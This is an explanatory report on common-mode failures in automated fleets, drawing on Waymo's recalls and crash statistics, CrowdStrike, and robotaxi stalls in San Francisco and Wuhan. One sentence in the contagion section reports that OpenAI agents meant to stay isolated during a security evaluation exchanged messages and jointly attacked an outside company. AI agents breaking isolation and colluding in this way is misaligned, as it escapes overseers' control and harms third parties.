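# Common-mode failures in automated fleets and the case for stricter error standards

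## Automated fleets and the argument for a stricter standard

An automated fleet is the set of all machines that run the same software. One company's robotaxis form a fleet, as do all the copies of an AI agent that a developer's customers use. Two cars with different owners in different states belong to the same fleet if the same program steers both. Shared software is mostly convenient, since engineers can correct a fault once and send the correction to every copy. But an undiscovered fault is also in every copy, and a situation that triggers it in one machine will probably trigger it in others.

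Many people conclude from the observation about copies that machines should have to make fewer errors than the people they replace. That conclusion is plausible, but it depends on several further steps, each of which needs its own evidence. Most of that evidence comes from road vehicles, because they come in large fleets, do a job that humans also do, and are covered by a law that requires manufacturers to report safety defects.

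### What the cars do and what they share

SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts driving automation into levels. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by US insurers, describes them in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Level 2 systems, such as Ford's BlueCruise, are driver assistance: a person must stay alert and ready to take over at all times. Level 4 systems do all the driving without human supervision, but only under certain conditions. Engineers call the full set of these conditions the operational design domain. It can include limits on road type and weather, and it often includes a geofence, a geographic boundary on where the system may operate. Level 3 cars, which drive themselves in specified conditions but can ask a person in the driver's seat to take over, are very rare. Level 5 cars, which would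 drive anywhere in any conditions, don't exist yet.

In a car with driver assistance, a software fault leads to a crash only if the driver fails to correct for it, and each car has a different driver. This safeguard is real but imperfect. IIHS points out that supervising a machine is monotonous, attention fades, and many drivers trust the technology too much. A driverless car has no supervising driver on board. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi subsidiary, has about 4,000 vehicles in more than ten US cities, according to Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026).

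Manufacturers change the software in automated cars with over-the-air (wireless) updates. A cautious company uses a staged rollout, releasing the new version to a growing fraction of the fleet and checking the results before each expansion. An update can remove a shared defect (a flaw in software, model or design present in every copy) from thousands of cars within days, but it can also introduce one.

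### Recalls when the remedy is code

US law requires a manufacturer that finds an unreasonable safety risk in its vehicles, or a breach of a specific performance standard, to notify the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator, and correct the problem. This process is called a recall, and the correction, or remedy, may be a few lines of code rather than a repair at a dealership. In *Over-the-air updates and regulatory recalls*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith (2024) argues that "recall" is still the right word for a software update that fixes a safety problem, however it reaches the car, but not for one that only makes an already reasonably safe system somewhat better.

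In September 2021 Tesla updated its Autopilot driver-assistance software to better identify parked emergency vehicles, but did not file a recall. NHTSA then wrote to the company that an over-the-air update that mitigates a safety defect requires a recall filing, as Morris (2021) reported for *Fortune*. The federal statute's section on *Notification procedures* requires a manufacturer's notice to describe the defect clearly, evaluate the risk and explain how to obtain a remedy, so a recall creates a written record of what was wrong with every copy of the software.

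In an enforcement bulletin on automated safety technologies, NHTSA (2016) declared that software and software updates are motor vehicle equipment, and described two ways to establish a defect in them. First, a significant number of failures in normal operation is enough, even if nobody can explain them, and "significant" only means more than trivial. Second, if engineers know the root cause of a hazard in software, a defect exists even if no car has failed yet. Whether the risk is unreasonable then depends on future harm, and if the hazard is serious enough, a very small number of expected injuries is sufficient. The bulletin also cites a 1977 appeals court ruling that a systematic and prevalent defect in a class of vehicles is on its face an unreasonable risk.

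A software defect in a fleet is nearly always systematic and prevalent, so American law already addresses shared defects to some extent, and it does so without reference to how well people drive. Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, and William Widen, a law professor at the University of Miami, write in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) that NHTSA looks for a specific behaviour or design flaw that it can tie to a pattern of losses, and has not historically weighed a vehicle's net safety against that of human drivers. A fleet could crash a tenth as often as people do and still face a recall over one unsafe behaviour.

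Smith distinguishes physical recalls, which require a workshop visit, from what he calls virtual recalls. A virtual recall barely inconveniences the owner, and he expects its completion rate to approach 100 percent. He also insists that an easy fix does not make the danger less serious. A manufacturer that once had weeks to make a decision may now have seconds to choose whether to disable a feature, restrict it or leave it running until a fix is ready. It must also decide how much to test the fix before sending it to everyone.

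### The human benchmark

The human benchmark is the crash or error rate of the people the system replaces, measured in comparable conditions. The usual test based on it is called positive risk balance. A German government ethics commission set out this test in 2017, in a rule that licensing is unjustifiable unless the system promises "at least a diminution in harm compared with human driving". *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) defines it slightly more loosely, as a computer driver being no less safe than a human driver and ideally safer.

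On the published figures, Waymo's cars pass easily. The most recent comparison comes from the company itself. It covers 271.3 million miles without a human driver, through June 2026, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo gives these rates per million miles:

| Crashes with | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% lower |
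| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower |
| An airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% lower |

The top row is based on only about three crashes, where the benchmark would predict about 58. The injury row is more reliable. Waymo builds the benchmark from police reports on passenger vehicles, leaves out freeways, gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most, and corrects the injury figure for the roughly one third of human injury crashes that are never reported to the police. The benchmark covers everyone who drives locally, including people who are drunk or tired. It also varies widely by city. Human drivers have 1.95 injury crashes per million miles in Phoenix and 6.71 in San Francisco, so an automated car with a rate of 3 would be considerably more dangerous than human drivers in Phoenix but much safer than those in San Francisco.

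IIHS based its announcement on its own comparison. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the narratives in the crash reports that companies must file with NHTSA and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. They counted 64 such crashes for Waymo over about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024, a rate 68 percent below that of human drivers. The rate of injury crashes was 81 percent lower, very close to Waymo's own figure. Results varied by city, with Waymo's rate 35 percent lower in San Francisco and 4 percent higher in Austin, where the sample was small. The study's sample included no fatal crashes.

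The agreement on injuries is reassuring, but the two comparisons are less independent than they look because IIHS had to use Waymo's mileage figures. Other companies don't publish their mileage, so nobody can calculate comparable rates for them. Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026) says this leaves the industry without a common yardstick. Teoh and colleagues call their method of reading narratives unsustainable as the number of incidents grows.

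Critics also object that the comparison sets new cars full of sensors against an average human fleet that includes many old vehicles. Infobae reports the complaint that automatic emergency braking may account for some of the difference. Koopman and Widen call the extreme version of this a risk subsidy, in which better brakes save enough people to hide the fact that the computer drives worse than a person would in the same car. Waymo replies that it is measuring its effect on the roads as they are, which is a reasonable thing to measure, and points to separate work with the insurer Swiss Re that compares its cars with the latest human-driven models. To argue that its cars are "safe enough", Waymo relies on a separate safety case, a structured argument with evidence that it prepares before releasing a version, rather than on the crash data.

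Shared defects pose a further problem that more miles of the same kind do not remove. Waymo calculates the uncertainty in its crash rates with a Poisson distribution, which treats crashes as independent events arriving at a steady rate. That may describe the past miles well enough, but it cannot account for a trigger (the situation in which a shared defect produces a failure) that has not occurred yet, or for a defect introduced by the next update. When Koopman and Widen wrote, robotaxi companies claimed one to three million miles each, and the two thought that assessing fatalities meaningfully might take a hundred times as many. Waymo has now driven about that far. But Koopman and Widen also warned that it is hard to add up miles across software upgrades, and that objection still applies, because the 271 million miles were driven by a succession of software versions and the current one drove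 only some of them.

### The argument in five premises

Set out in full, the case for holding machines to a stricter error rate looks like this:

1. The copies in a fleet share their defects.
2. Shared defects make losses concentrated and fat-tailed, meaning that extreme losses are far more probable than independent errors with the same average would make them.
3. Human errors are largely independent of one another.
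4. Concentrated losses are worse than scattered losses with the same average.
5. A lower tolerated error rate is the right response.

The first premise is nearly true by definition where the software is identical. How often a shared defect leads to shared failures is still an open question, because a defect causes no failure until something triggers it. Engineers call two or more failures with one underlying cause a common-cause failure, and a common-mode failure if the copies also fail in the same way. The cause can be outside the car. Koopman and Widen mention a group of robotaxis that got stuck in San Francisco after a concert elsewhere in the area overloaded the mobile phone network.

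Premise 2 is a statistical claim, which a hypothetical fleet can illustrate. Suppose the fleet averages ten injury crashes a year. If the crashes are independent, most years will have between about five and fifteen, and a year with thirty would be extremely rare. Now suppose the fleet has no injury crashes in ninety-nine years out of a hundred and a thousand in the remaining year, when conditions trigger a defect across the whole fleet. The average is still ten, but a regulator who watched this second fleet for a decade would most likely see no injury crashes.

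The argument also depends on premise 3, that people do not tend to fail together as machines do. If they did, in the same fog or on the same holiday weekend, shared failures would not justify a stricter standard for machines than for people. Premise 4 is at least partly a value judgment. Someone who cares only about the total number of people hurt over a century would have no reason to prefer either fleet.

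Koopman and Widen are the natural authorities to cite for this argument, but they support only part of it. They say that using the same computer driver in every vehicle allows fleet-wide learning and improvement but also introduces a source of common-cause failures. For example, a faulty update could cause a cluster of severe crashes before the company can withdraw it, or a power cut could turn off the traffic signals and confuse hundreds of cars at once. They think human drivers are unlikely to fail in this way, and that forecasts which assume random independent failures may therefore be invalid. This covers premise 1 and a good part of premises 2 and 3. However, they offer it as a reason to distrust early predictions of safety and to judge vehicles by several criteria at once, and they don't derive a stricter error rate from it. Their concession about learning also matters, because a human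 driver who learns from a near miss improves only one driver, while a fleet that learns from it improves every copy. The shared computer driver that concentrates losses may therefore also lower the average loss.

### Three different conclusions

Premise 5 is easy to accept without noticing. Someone who accepts the first four premises has good reason to think that the average error rate is an incomplete measure of a fleet's safety, but it doesn't follow that the average should be lower. The argument could lead to at least three different demands, which people often confuse.

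Premise 5 requires a lower average error rate. It sets a margin, the factor by which the error rate tolerated in a machine lies below the human benchmark, and proposals for that factor run as high as ten or a hundred. But the average can fall without reducing the risk of a terrible year. Suppose the fleet with one terrible year in a hundred also has ninety ordinary, unconnected crashes a year, which brings its average to one hundred. If engineers then eliminate all ninety, the average drops tenfold, but the terrible year remains just as likely and as severe. The share of the failure rate that is due to shared causes, which reliability engineers call the beta factor, rises from 10 percent to 100 percent.

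A separate limit on shared defects would directly address the risk of a terrible year by capping the probability that one cause produces many failures, whatever the average. Recall law already does something similar for individual defects, but only once someone has found the defect or its failures have begun to appear. A limit that also covered unknown defects would require an estimate of how many remain, which is much harder to verify than a crash rate.

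A limit on exposure works even when nobody knows what the defect is. Exposure is the number of copies in use multiplied by the time or distance they operate. If a new version runs in a hundred cars, it can fail in at most a hundred. Geofences, staged rollouts and caps on fleet size all limit exposure.

However, holding back cars that are already safer than human drivers leads to more crashes. By Waymo's figures, average local drivers have about three more injury crashes per million miles than its cars do. A cap on exposure allows those extra crashes every year it lasts, and so does a margin so strict that it keeps the cars off the road.

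## What makes failures common-mode

Common-mode failures share a cause and happen in the same way, as when every car with a certain program misreads the same lane marking. A flood that shorts out a pump and washes away the road to it causes two different kinds of failure, so they are common-cause but not common-mode. Usage varies between fields, and the industrial safety standard IEC 61508 uses "common cause" where other standards use "common mode", as Ashmore, Hadley and Sharp (2023) note in *Reducing the Risk of a Software Common Mode Failure*.

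McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, define common-mode failures as systems failing in the same way at the same time. The timing condition makes sense for equipment with a backup. If an aircraft's two computers fail a month apart, one covers for the other, but if they fail in the same second the aircraft has neither. Robotaxis don't back each other up. If a car hits a cyclist in Phoenix in March and an identical car makes the same mistake in Austin in May, the cars still share a defect. For a fleet, it is therefore better to leave timing out of the definition and consider it separately.

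### Why copies of software fail alike

A random fault appears at an unpredictable time, through wear, heat or a flaw in one particular part. One bearing may break while another from the same factory lasts ten more years. A systematic fault is in the design, specification or code, so it is present from the start and causes a failure whenever certain conditions occur. Replacing the part with an identical one doesn't fix it. Software doesn't wear out, so its faults are systematic, even if its failures look random because those conditions occur irregularly.

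Engineers often protect a machine against random faults by installing two or three of the same part. Ashmore and colleagues explain that this doesn't protect against a software fault if identical copies receive identical inputs. The Ariane 5 rocket carried two inertial reference systems, which track position and motion, with the same hardware and software. The active one shut down when a number grew too large for the program to handle. The backup had shut down moments earlier for the same reason.

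An example from BMW's engineers and their co-authors shows how much protection depends on independence. Werling, Faller and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving*, consider a car with a camera, a lidar (a laser scanner) and a radar that brakes if at least two of the three detect a pedestrian. From a sample of 1,000 encounters they estimate that the sensors miss about 1, 2 and 3 pedestrians in a thousand. If the misses are independent, the probability that at least two sensors miss the same pedestrian is

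p₁p₂ + p₁p₃ + p₂p₃ − 2p₁p₂p₃ ≈ 0.000011,

or about one in 90,000. The authors assume independence for this first analysis because the sensors work on different principles. But suppose heavy spray hides one pedestrian in 10,000 from two sensors at once. The car then fails to brake about once in 9,000 encounters, ten times as often, and the spray accounts for nine tenths of the failures. Yet it would barely change the error rate of any single sensor, so tests of the sensors one at a time could easily miss it.

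Cars running identical software don't always fail together, because they receive different inputs. In June 2020, all three primary flight control computers of a China Airlines Airbus A330 failed almost simultaneously as it touched down. The crew lost the ground spoilers, thrust reversers and automatic brakes, braked by hand, and stopped about 30 feet before the end of the runway. According to Ashmore and colleagues, the software had supported more than 8.7 million flight cycles, and the problem had not been observed on any other occasion. The three computers failed together on nearly the same inputs, but the conditions that triggered the failure had apparently never occurred before in the fleet.

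Reliability engineers use the term coupling factor for whatever exposes several components to the same cause. It explains why the root cause of one car's failure made other cars fail too. Shared software is the obvious coupling factor in a fleet, but the cars may also share a map, a mobile network, a remote assistance centre, a maintenance crew and the weather. Different companies can share some of these, so two robotaxi companies with entirely different software can still lose the same mobile network at the same time.

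### Four patterns

What the copies share and when it takes effect together give four patterns:

| Pattern | What connects the failures | When the copies fail |
|---|---|---|
| Scattered triggers | A shared defect that each copy meets in its own time | One after another |
| One wide trigger | A shared defect and an event that reaches many copies | At once |
| Failed service | A network, map or remote assistance centre that all the copies need | At once, or as the service degrades |
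| Contagion | The behaviour of other copies | In a chain |

Most vehicle recalls over software belong to the first row. Software faults that survive testing tend to appear only on a small share of possible inputs, and cars on different streets rarely meet the same unusual situation in the same hour. A wide trigger, such as a particular date or a faulty update, removes this protection by giving every copy the same input.

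A failed service can stop cars whose software works as designed. It is often debatable whether to blame the service or the cars' dependence on it. A car that stops in a motorway lane whenever it loses its connection arguably has a defect that stays hidden while the network works.

In contagion, the first failure spreads to copies that would otherwise have carried on normally, whereas copies that share a cause would have failed even without the first failure. Separating the copies stops contagion but does nothing about a defect that each of them already contains. In July 2026, many OpenAI agents that were meant to work in isolation during a security evaluation exchanged messages and took part together in an attack on an outside company. Agents that run the same model may also behave alike without exchanging messages, so contagion and common cause can be hard to distinguish in such a case.

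### The CrowdStrike update of July 2024

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a new configuration file to Windows computers that ran its Falcon program. Microsoft estimated that about 8.5 million of them crashed. In an analysis that August, CrowdStrike traced the crashes to a mismatch that had been in the program for months. One part of the program expected 21 input values and another supplied only 20. Earlier files had never used the 21st value, so the mismatch did no harm. The July file used it, and the program tried to read data that wasn't there. Falcon runs in the core of the operating system, so Windows crashed too.

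The machines shared a defect, and CrowdStrike itself triggered it on many of them at once by sending them the same file. The company withdrew the file after 78 minutes, faster than most recalls, but many of the computers crashed again on every restart before they could download a correction, so technicians had to repair them by hand. The defect had gone undetected through months of normal operation on millions of machines because none of them had received an input that triggered it.

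### The San Francisco power cut of December 2025

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a PG&E substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic signals went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but in some cases a car sends a request to a remote assistant and waits for confirmation before it goes. In a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, Waymo (2026) reports that it detected the first signal failures at about noon and had no notable trouble for several hours. At about 5 p.m., requests rose well above normal, replies slowed, and some cars sat waiting at intersections. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m.

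Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars were in the affected area at some point. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes that the company logged as needing outside help. More than 96 percent of these stops ended with the car driving on by itself, and staff had to retrieve the other cars. Waymo cautions that some of the stops were unrelated to dark signals. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) and the county's transportation authority, SFCTA, both report more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but that is the number of stops, not cars. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars also crossed more than 7,000 dark signals successfully.

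The delay before the trouble began is consistent with an overloaded queue. Waymo told the city's supervisors that it had 70 remote operators for about 3,000 vehicles nationwide, KQED reported. Suppose, for illustration, that all 70 are on duty and each request takes a minute, so they can answer 70 a minute. If each car sends one request an hour, 50 arrive every minute and hardly any car has to wait. Then 800 cars in a city that has lost power each start sending one every ten minutes. The total rises to about 117 a minute, and the queue at first grows by nearly 50 a minute. Staffing that easily handles independent requests can therefore be overwhelmed suddenly when many cars need help at once.

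The stalled cars got in the way of the emergency response. The *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (SFMTA, 2026) list 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. One stopped car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on the line, mostly on hold. Reports peaked between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended the service, because the suspension didn't remove the cars already on the streets. SFMTA concedes that its records make it hard to separate the effect of the cars from that of the power cut, but suspects that busy staff left many incidents unrecorded.

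Observers disagreed about what had failed. Koopman told Fortune (2025) that it was an "operational management failure" and did not look like a software failure in the cars. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that mobile networks also went down, a factor that Waymo's public explanation leaves out. Waymo blames the spike in confirmation requests. It says it introduced the requests out of caution when it first deployed the cars, and is now adapting them to its present scale.

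Waymo's explanation supports Koopman's view up to a point, since the cars did what their designers intended. But every car had the same rule about when to send a request, and that rule suited a small fleet much better than a large one, so it fits the definition of a shared defect. The incident also fits other rows of the table. The power cut was the wide trigger, and remote assistance was the shared service that failed under the load. There was some contagion too, because some robotaxis were blocking others, so clearing a street might require moving particular cars first, according to a commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society.

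None of these stops was a crash, so they aren't counted in the injury rates that Waymo compares with those of human drivers. A fleet could meet a very strict standard for injury crashes per mile and still block ambulances across a third of a city.

Waymo has since changed the system so that it can tell the whole fleet about a regional power cut. The company's product director explained that cars that meet dark signals then don't need to contact remote assistance (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). This reduces the load on the shared service when it is most likely to fail, but an error in the new fleet-wide message would reach every car.

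### The Wuhan stoppage of March 2026

The Wuhan case is less well documented. On the evening of 31 March 2026, robotaxis from Apollo Go, a service of the Chinese technology company Baidu, stopped in the middle of roads across the city. Police received the first reports at 8:57 p.m., according to Caixin Global's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). In Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say*, a traffic officer said that at least 100 cars were affected, and police attributed the stoppage to a "system failure" and reported no injuries. Apollo Go had more than 1,000 driverless cars in Wuhan, according to Singh's *Robotaxi chaos in China as Baidu cars stall mid-traffic after system glitch*, so the known stoppage involved perhaps a tenth of the local fleet. Videos showed that other vehicles had run into some of the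 stopped robotaxis, according to Wang's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (2026).

The most specific explanation, though unconfirmed, is a failed service. 凤凰网's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), a commentary on a Chinese news site, says that the cars lost contact with Baidu's cloud platform, which activated a rule to stop on the spot. If so, a safety rule that is sensible for one car on a quiet street stopped dozens of cars on ring roads. This would not explain why most of the fleet apparently was unaffected. The same commentary describes a draft national standard that would require an automated car's onboard system to handle a lost connection.

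After the Baidu outage, China suspended new licences for level 4 vehicles, which also affected Baidu's competitors Pony AI and WeRide (Bloomberg, *China Suspends Autonomous Driving Permits After Baidu Outage*, 2026). China had restored authorisations by late July (San Vicente, *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis après les incidents*, 2026).

### How much time each pattern leaves

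The patterns differ most in how much a company can still do after the first failure. Suppose all 4,000 cars in a fleet share a defect, and each car meets the conditions that trigger it once every ten years on average. The fleet then has about 400 failures a year, or slightly more than one a day. If the company takes two weeks from the first failure to recognise the defect and restrict the cars, about 15 more failures happen, or about half that many if it takes one week.

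Now suppose that the trigger reaches all 4,000 cars in the same minute. They all fail before anyone can read the first report. A fast reaction can still shorten the disruption, but only precautions taken beforehand can reduce the number of cars that fail. The same is true when a service stops abruptly.

When triggers are scattered, there is time to respond only if someone recognises that the early failures share a cause, and the first one usually looks like an isolated accident. With contagion, the time available depends on how fast failures spread. Cars blocking a street spread them slowly, while software agents that exchange messages could spread them in seconds.

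A failed service can also give more warning than the simple picture suggests. In San Francisco, about five hours passed between the first dark traffic signals and the surge in requests, and Waymo kept carrying passengers for most of an hour after that. The company has since added an internal alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals so it can respond earlier.

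## What fleet-wide recalls show

US recall filings record when companies recognised that scattered failures shared a cause. A manufacturer that decides on a recall must send NHTSA a Part 573 report, normally within five working days. The company must describe the defect, state how many vehicles may have it, estimate what percentage of them do, and give a dated account of how it found the defect. These reports are the best available test of premise 1, that the copies in a fleet share their defects.

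The estimated percentage of recalled cars that have the defect can be very small for a mechanical part, because a supplier may have made only a few bad bolts. It is 100 percent in all six Waymo reports from February 2024 to June 2026. Waymo got this figure by looking up which software each car was running, not by examining each car for the fault. Any car with an affected version has the defect by definition.

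### Waymo's eight recalls

Press counts of Waymo's recalls disagree, so counting the filings is safer. *Waymo Llc Safety Recalls*, an unofficial copy of NHTSA's data from August 2026, lists six recalls and 13,057 vehicles, which matches the sum of the six reports. Waymo filed two more on 19 November 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*, so there have been at least eight.

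| Filed | Defect | Vehicles | Known incidents | Injuries | First known incident to filing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feb 2024 | Mispredicted the motion of a vehicle towed at an angle | 444 | 2 collisions | None | 64 days |
| Jun 2024 | Could hit a pole standing within the road | 672 | 1 collision | None | 20 days |
| May 2025 | Hit gates, chains and similar barriers | 1,212 | 16 collisions | None | About 29 months |
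| Dec 2025 | Drove on past stopped school buses | 3,067 | At least 13, with 12 citations | None | 77 days |
| May 2026 | Slowed but did not stop for flooded lanes on faster roads | 3,791 | 1 | None described; the car was empty | 11 days |
| Jun 2026 | Entered freeway construction zones | 3,871 | 13 | None reported | 62 days |
| Nov 2026 | Entered closed freeway lanes and kept driving | 4,488 | 11 | None reported | At most 49 days |
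| Nov 2026 | Moved off against an officer's hand signal | 4,488 | 1 collision | Not stated | 195 days |

The last column runs to the earliest known filing date, because companies amend their reports and one recall can have several dates. Two unofficial copies of NHTSA's records, *Ads software error may cause crash* (2024) and *Vehicle may pass a stopped school bus* (2025), supply that date for the towed-vehicle and school-bus recalls. The vehicle count and closed-lane incidents for the November pair come from Rivers's *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026). The date of the hand-signal crash comes from AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, which is a weaker source than a filing.

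The vehicle counts also show how fast the fleet has grown. The affected software was in 444 cars in the first recall and 4,488 in the last two, a tenfold increase in less than three years. These counts are not exact fleet sizes, since the construction-zone recall, for example, covers only cars that can drive on freeways without a human. If a defect causes one failure per thousand car-years, a fleet of 444 cars would have one such failure about every 27 months, and a fleet of 4,488 about every 12 weeks. Growth alone therefore exposes hidden defects sooner, so the rise in Waymo's recalls from two each in 2024 and 2025 to four in 2026 doesn't show that its software got worse.

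### The construction-zone recall, step by step

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) gives the most detailed chronology. Waymo wrote it, as manufacturers do for all such reports. On 11 April 2026, a Waymo car in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into a planned freeway construction zone. Five more such events occurred there on 19 April. Waymo's Field Safety Committee began meeting the next day and restricted freeway driving until the company had improved the cars' ability to recognize closures.

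On 18 May, seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closure and into freeway lanes with active construction. The committee restricted freeway driving again the following day. Waymo's separate Safety Board reviewed the matter on 1 June, asked for more information, and decided on a recall on 8 June. NHTSA dates Waymo's first report to 12 June.

The 17 June version gave NHTSA only a general promise of software improvements, but the 2 July version describes the remedy. The new software recognises construction zones better, gives them more weight relative to other freeway hazards, and slows the car when it may be inside one. Waymo began installing the software on 16 June, resumed freeway trips on 25 June and had updated every driverless car by 29 June.

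Twelve of the thirteen events happened on two days. If the thirteen had occurred independently over the 38 days from first to last, the chance of any single day having seven or more would be less than one in 100,000. The likely explanation is that a closure stays in place for hours while cars running the same software arrive one after another. This pattern falls somewhere between scattered triggers and one wide trigger. Clustered failures also leave less time to respond than evenly spread ones. The committee met within a day of each cluster, but by then five cars had made the mistake in Phoenix and seven in the Bay Area.

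It is less clear that all thirteen events had the same cause. Waymo writes that its software gave too much weight to avoiding other hazards on the freeway, did not recognise the construction zone, or both. These are different faults, so the recall may cover two shared defects. The report's field for describing the cause is empty, and in the other five reports it is either empty or marked "not reported". The number of recalls is therefore a poor guide to the number of defects. The closed-lane recall of November concerns very similar behaviour, so one persistent defect may also have led to two recalls.

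Waymo also does not give the number of cars that met the same closures and handled them correctly. Without that number, nobody can calculate how likely a car was to fail when it met one. If seven of seven cars drove through the cones, the fleet behaved almost like a single driver. If seven of seventy did, small differences in traffic, position or timing were enough for most of the cars to avoid the error.

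### Same software, same mistake

The towed-vehicle recall comes closest to a controlled experiment. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024), Waymo describes a tow truck in Phoenix on 11 December 2023 that was pulling a pickup backwards and at an angle, so that it stuck out into the next lane. A Waymo car mispredicted the pickup's motion and hit it. The tow truck kept going, and several minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. Both collisions were at low relative speed and injured no one, but two cars running the same program had made the same mistake about the same unusual object. If the second car had run a different program, or had received information about the first car's mistake in time, there might have been only one collision.

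Other defects need a much less likely combination of circumstances. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024), a Waymo car could hit a pole if four things were true together:

- The pole stood within the boundaries of the road, and the map showed no hard edge around it.
- The car's perception system gave the pole a low damage score.
- The pole was in the car's intended path, for example as it pulled over.
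- No other object nearby would have made the car steer away.

If each of these four conditions held independently in one pullover out of twenty, all four would coincide once in 160,000 pullovers. The real figures are unknown, but this is how 672 cars can share a defect that causes only one known collision, with a utility pole in an alley. The cars shared an outdated map as well as a program, and Waymo had to correct both.

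A shared defect can also arrive on a known date. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo traces the school-bus failures to its software release of 20 August 2025. Its cars already had a feature to keep them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. The new release changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions. With both in place, a car that had stopped for a school bus could classify itself as blocking the bus and drive on, even though the bus still had its stop arm out or its red lights flashing. Waymo deployed the release broadly in mid-September, and the first known event came on 22 September. The old feature had apparently not caused the problem by itself, so testing either part alone might well have missed it.

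Before deciding on that recall, Waymo's Safety Board looked at how often human drivers illegally pass school buses. It evidently didn't treat the comparison as decisive, which fits the way recall law works. (Whether the update cured the behaviour is now the subject of a federal query.)

The flood recall shows that an automated car can recognise a hazard and still drive into it. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo reports that an empty car on a road with a 40 mph limit detected floodwater it might not be able to cross, slowed down, and drove in. That one event led to a recall of 3,791 vehicles. The Next Web's *Waymo recalls 3,791 robotaxis after a vehicle drove into a flooded road* (2026) says federal regulators identified the flaw, but according to Waymo's chronology, its own Safety Board decided on the recall four days after the event. At that point the company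 had tightened weather limits and revised its maps but had no permanent fix, and NHTSA told it to file an amended report once it had one.

These cases support a qualified version of premise 1. The copies share a tendency to fail under certain conditions, which may be common, such as encountering a school bus, or rare, such as encountering a pickup being dragged sideways. "One hundred percent" in a recall report is the share of cars that have the tendency. It doesn't measure how often they meet the conditions or what happens when they do.

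### Cruise and Zoox

The most serious injury connected with a robotaxi recall involved Cruise, then a General Motors subsidiary. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which also hit her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the impact as a side collision and pulled the car over, dragging her about 20 feet. Cruise recalled the software in 950 cars the next month.

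Pulling over after a minor collision is usually sensible, and every car in the fleet had the same rule for it. Cruise estimated that without the update, a similar collision with a risk of serious injury might recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. At that rate, a small company could run its fleet for years without seeing one, but the 271 million miles that Waymo's cars have now driven would produce about three to 27.

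Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi subsidiary, has recalled much smaller fleets. In May 2025 it recalled the software in 270 vehicles after one of them misjudged an approaching car in Las Vegas and the two collided. In December 2025 it recalled 332 vehicles because they sometimes crossed the centre line near intersections or stopped where they blocked oncoming traffic. Zoox had found 62 instances and no collisions.

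### When the defect is in the supervision of the driver

In December 2023, Tesla's recall 23V838 covered about 2.03 million cars in the United States, roughly 450 times as many as Waymo's largest recall. It concerned Autosteer, the part of Autopilot that keeps a car in its lane. NHTSA argued that Autosteer's controls might not prevent drivers from misusing it, by looking away for too long or by using it on unsuitable roads. Tesla did not accept the agency's analysis but agreed to add alerts and checks through a software update.

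This is a different kind of defect from those in the Waymo reports. A driving error is a mistake in what the car does, such as steering into a closed lane. A defect in driver monitoring leaves the steering as it was, but makes it less likely that the person behind the wheel will notice a mistake in time. For a level 2 system, to a first approximation,

crash rate = rate of dangerous driving errors × probability that the driver fails to correct one.

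Suppose the software makes a dangerous error every 10,000 miles and attentive drivers miss one error in a hundred. The cars will crash once per million miles. If weak driver monitoring lets attention slip until drivers miss one in twenty, the cars will crash five times as often with the same driving software. The monitoring defect multiplies the harm from every kind of driving error, including errors that engineers have not discovered.

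Shared monitoring also makes the drivers less independent of each other. Two million people have different habits and eyesight, and they don't all look at their phones at the same moment, but a program that lets them all look away for the same length of time weakens the human safeguard in every car. The crashes are still scattered, because each one requires a driving error and an inattentive driver at the same time. In this respect, 23V838 resembles a recall for weak brakes more than a power cut that stops hundreds of robotaxis at once.

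It is also the clearest case of a fleet-wide software recall that followed extensive harm. When NHTSA closed its investigation in April 2024, it reported at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable driver misuse had apparently played a role. It then opened a new inquiry into whether the update was adequate.

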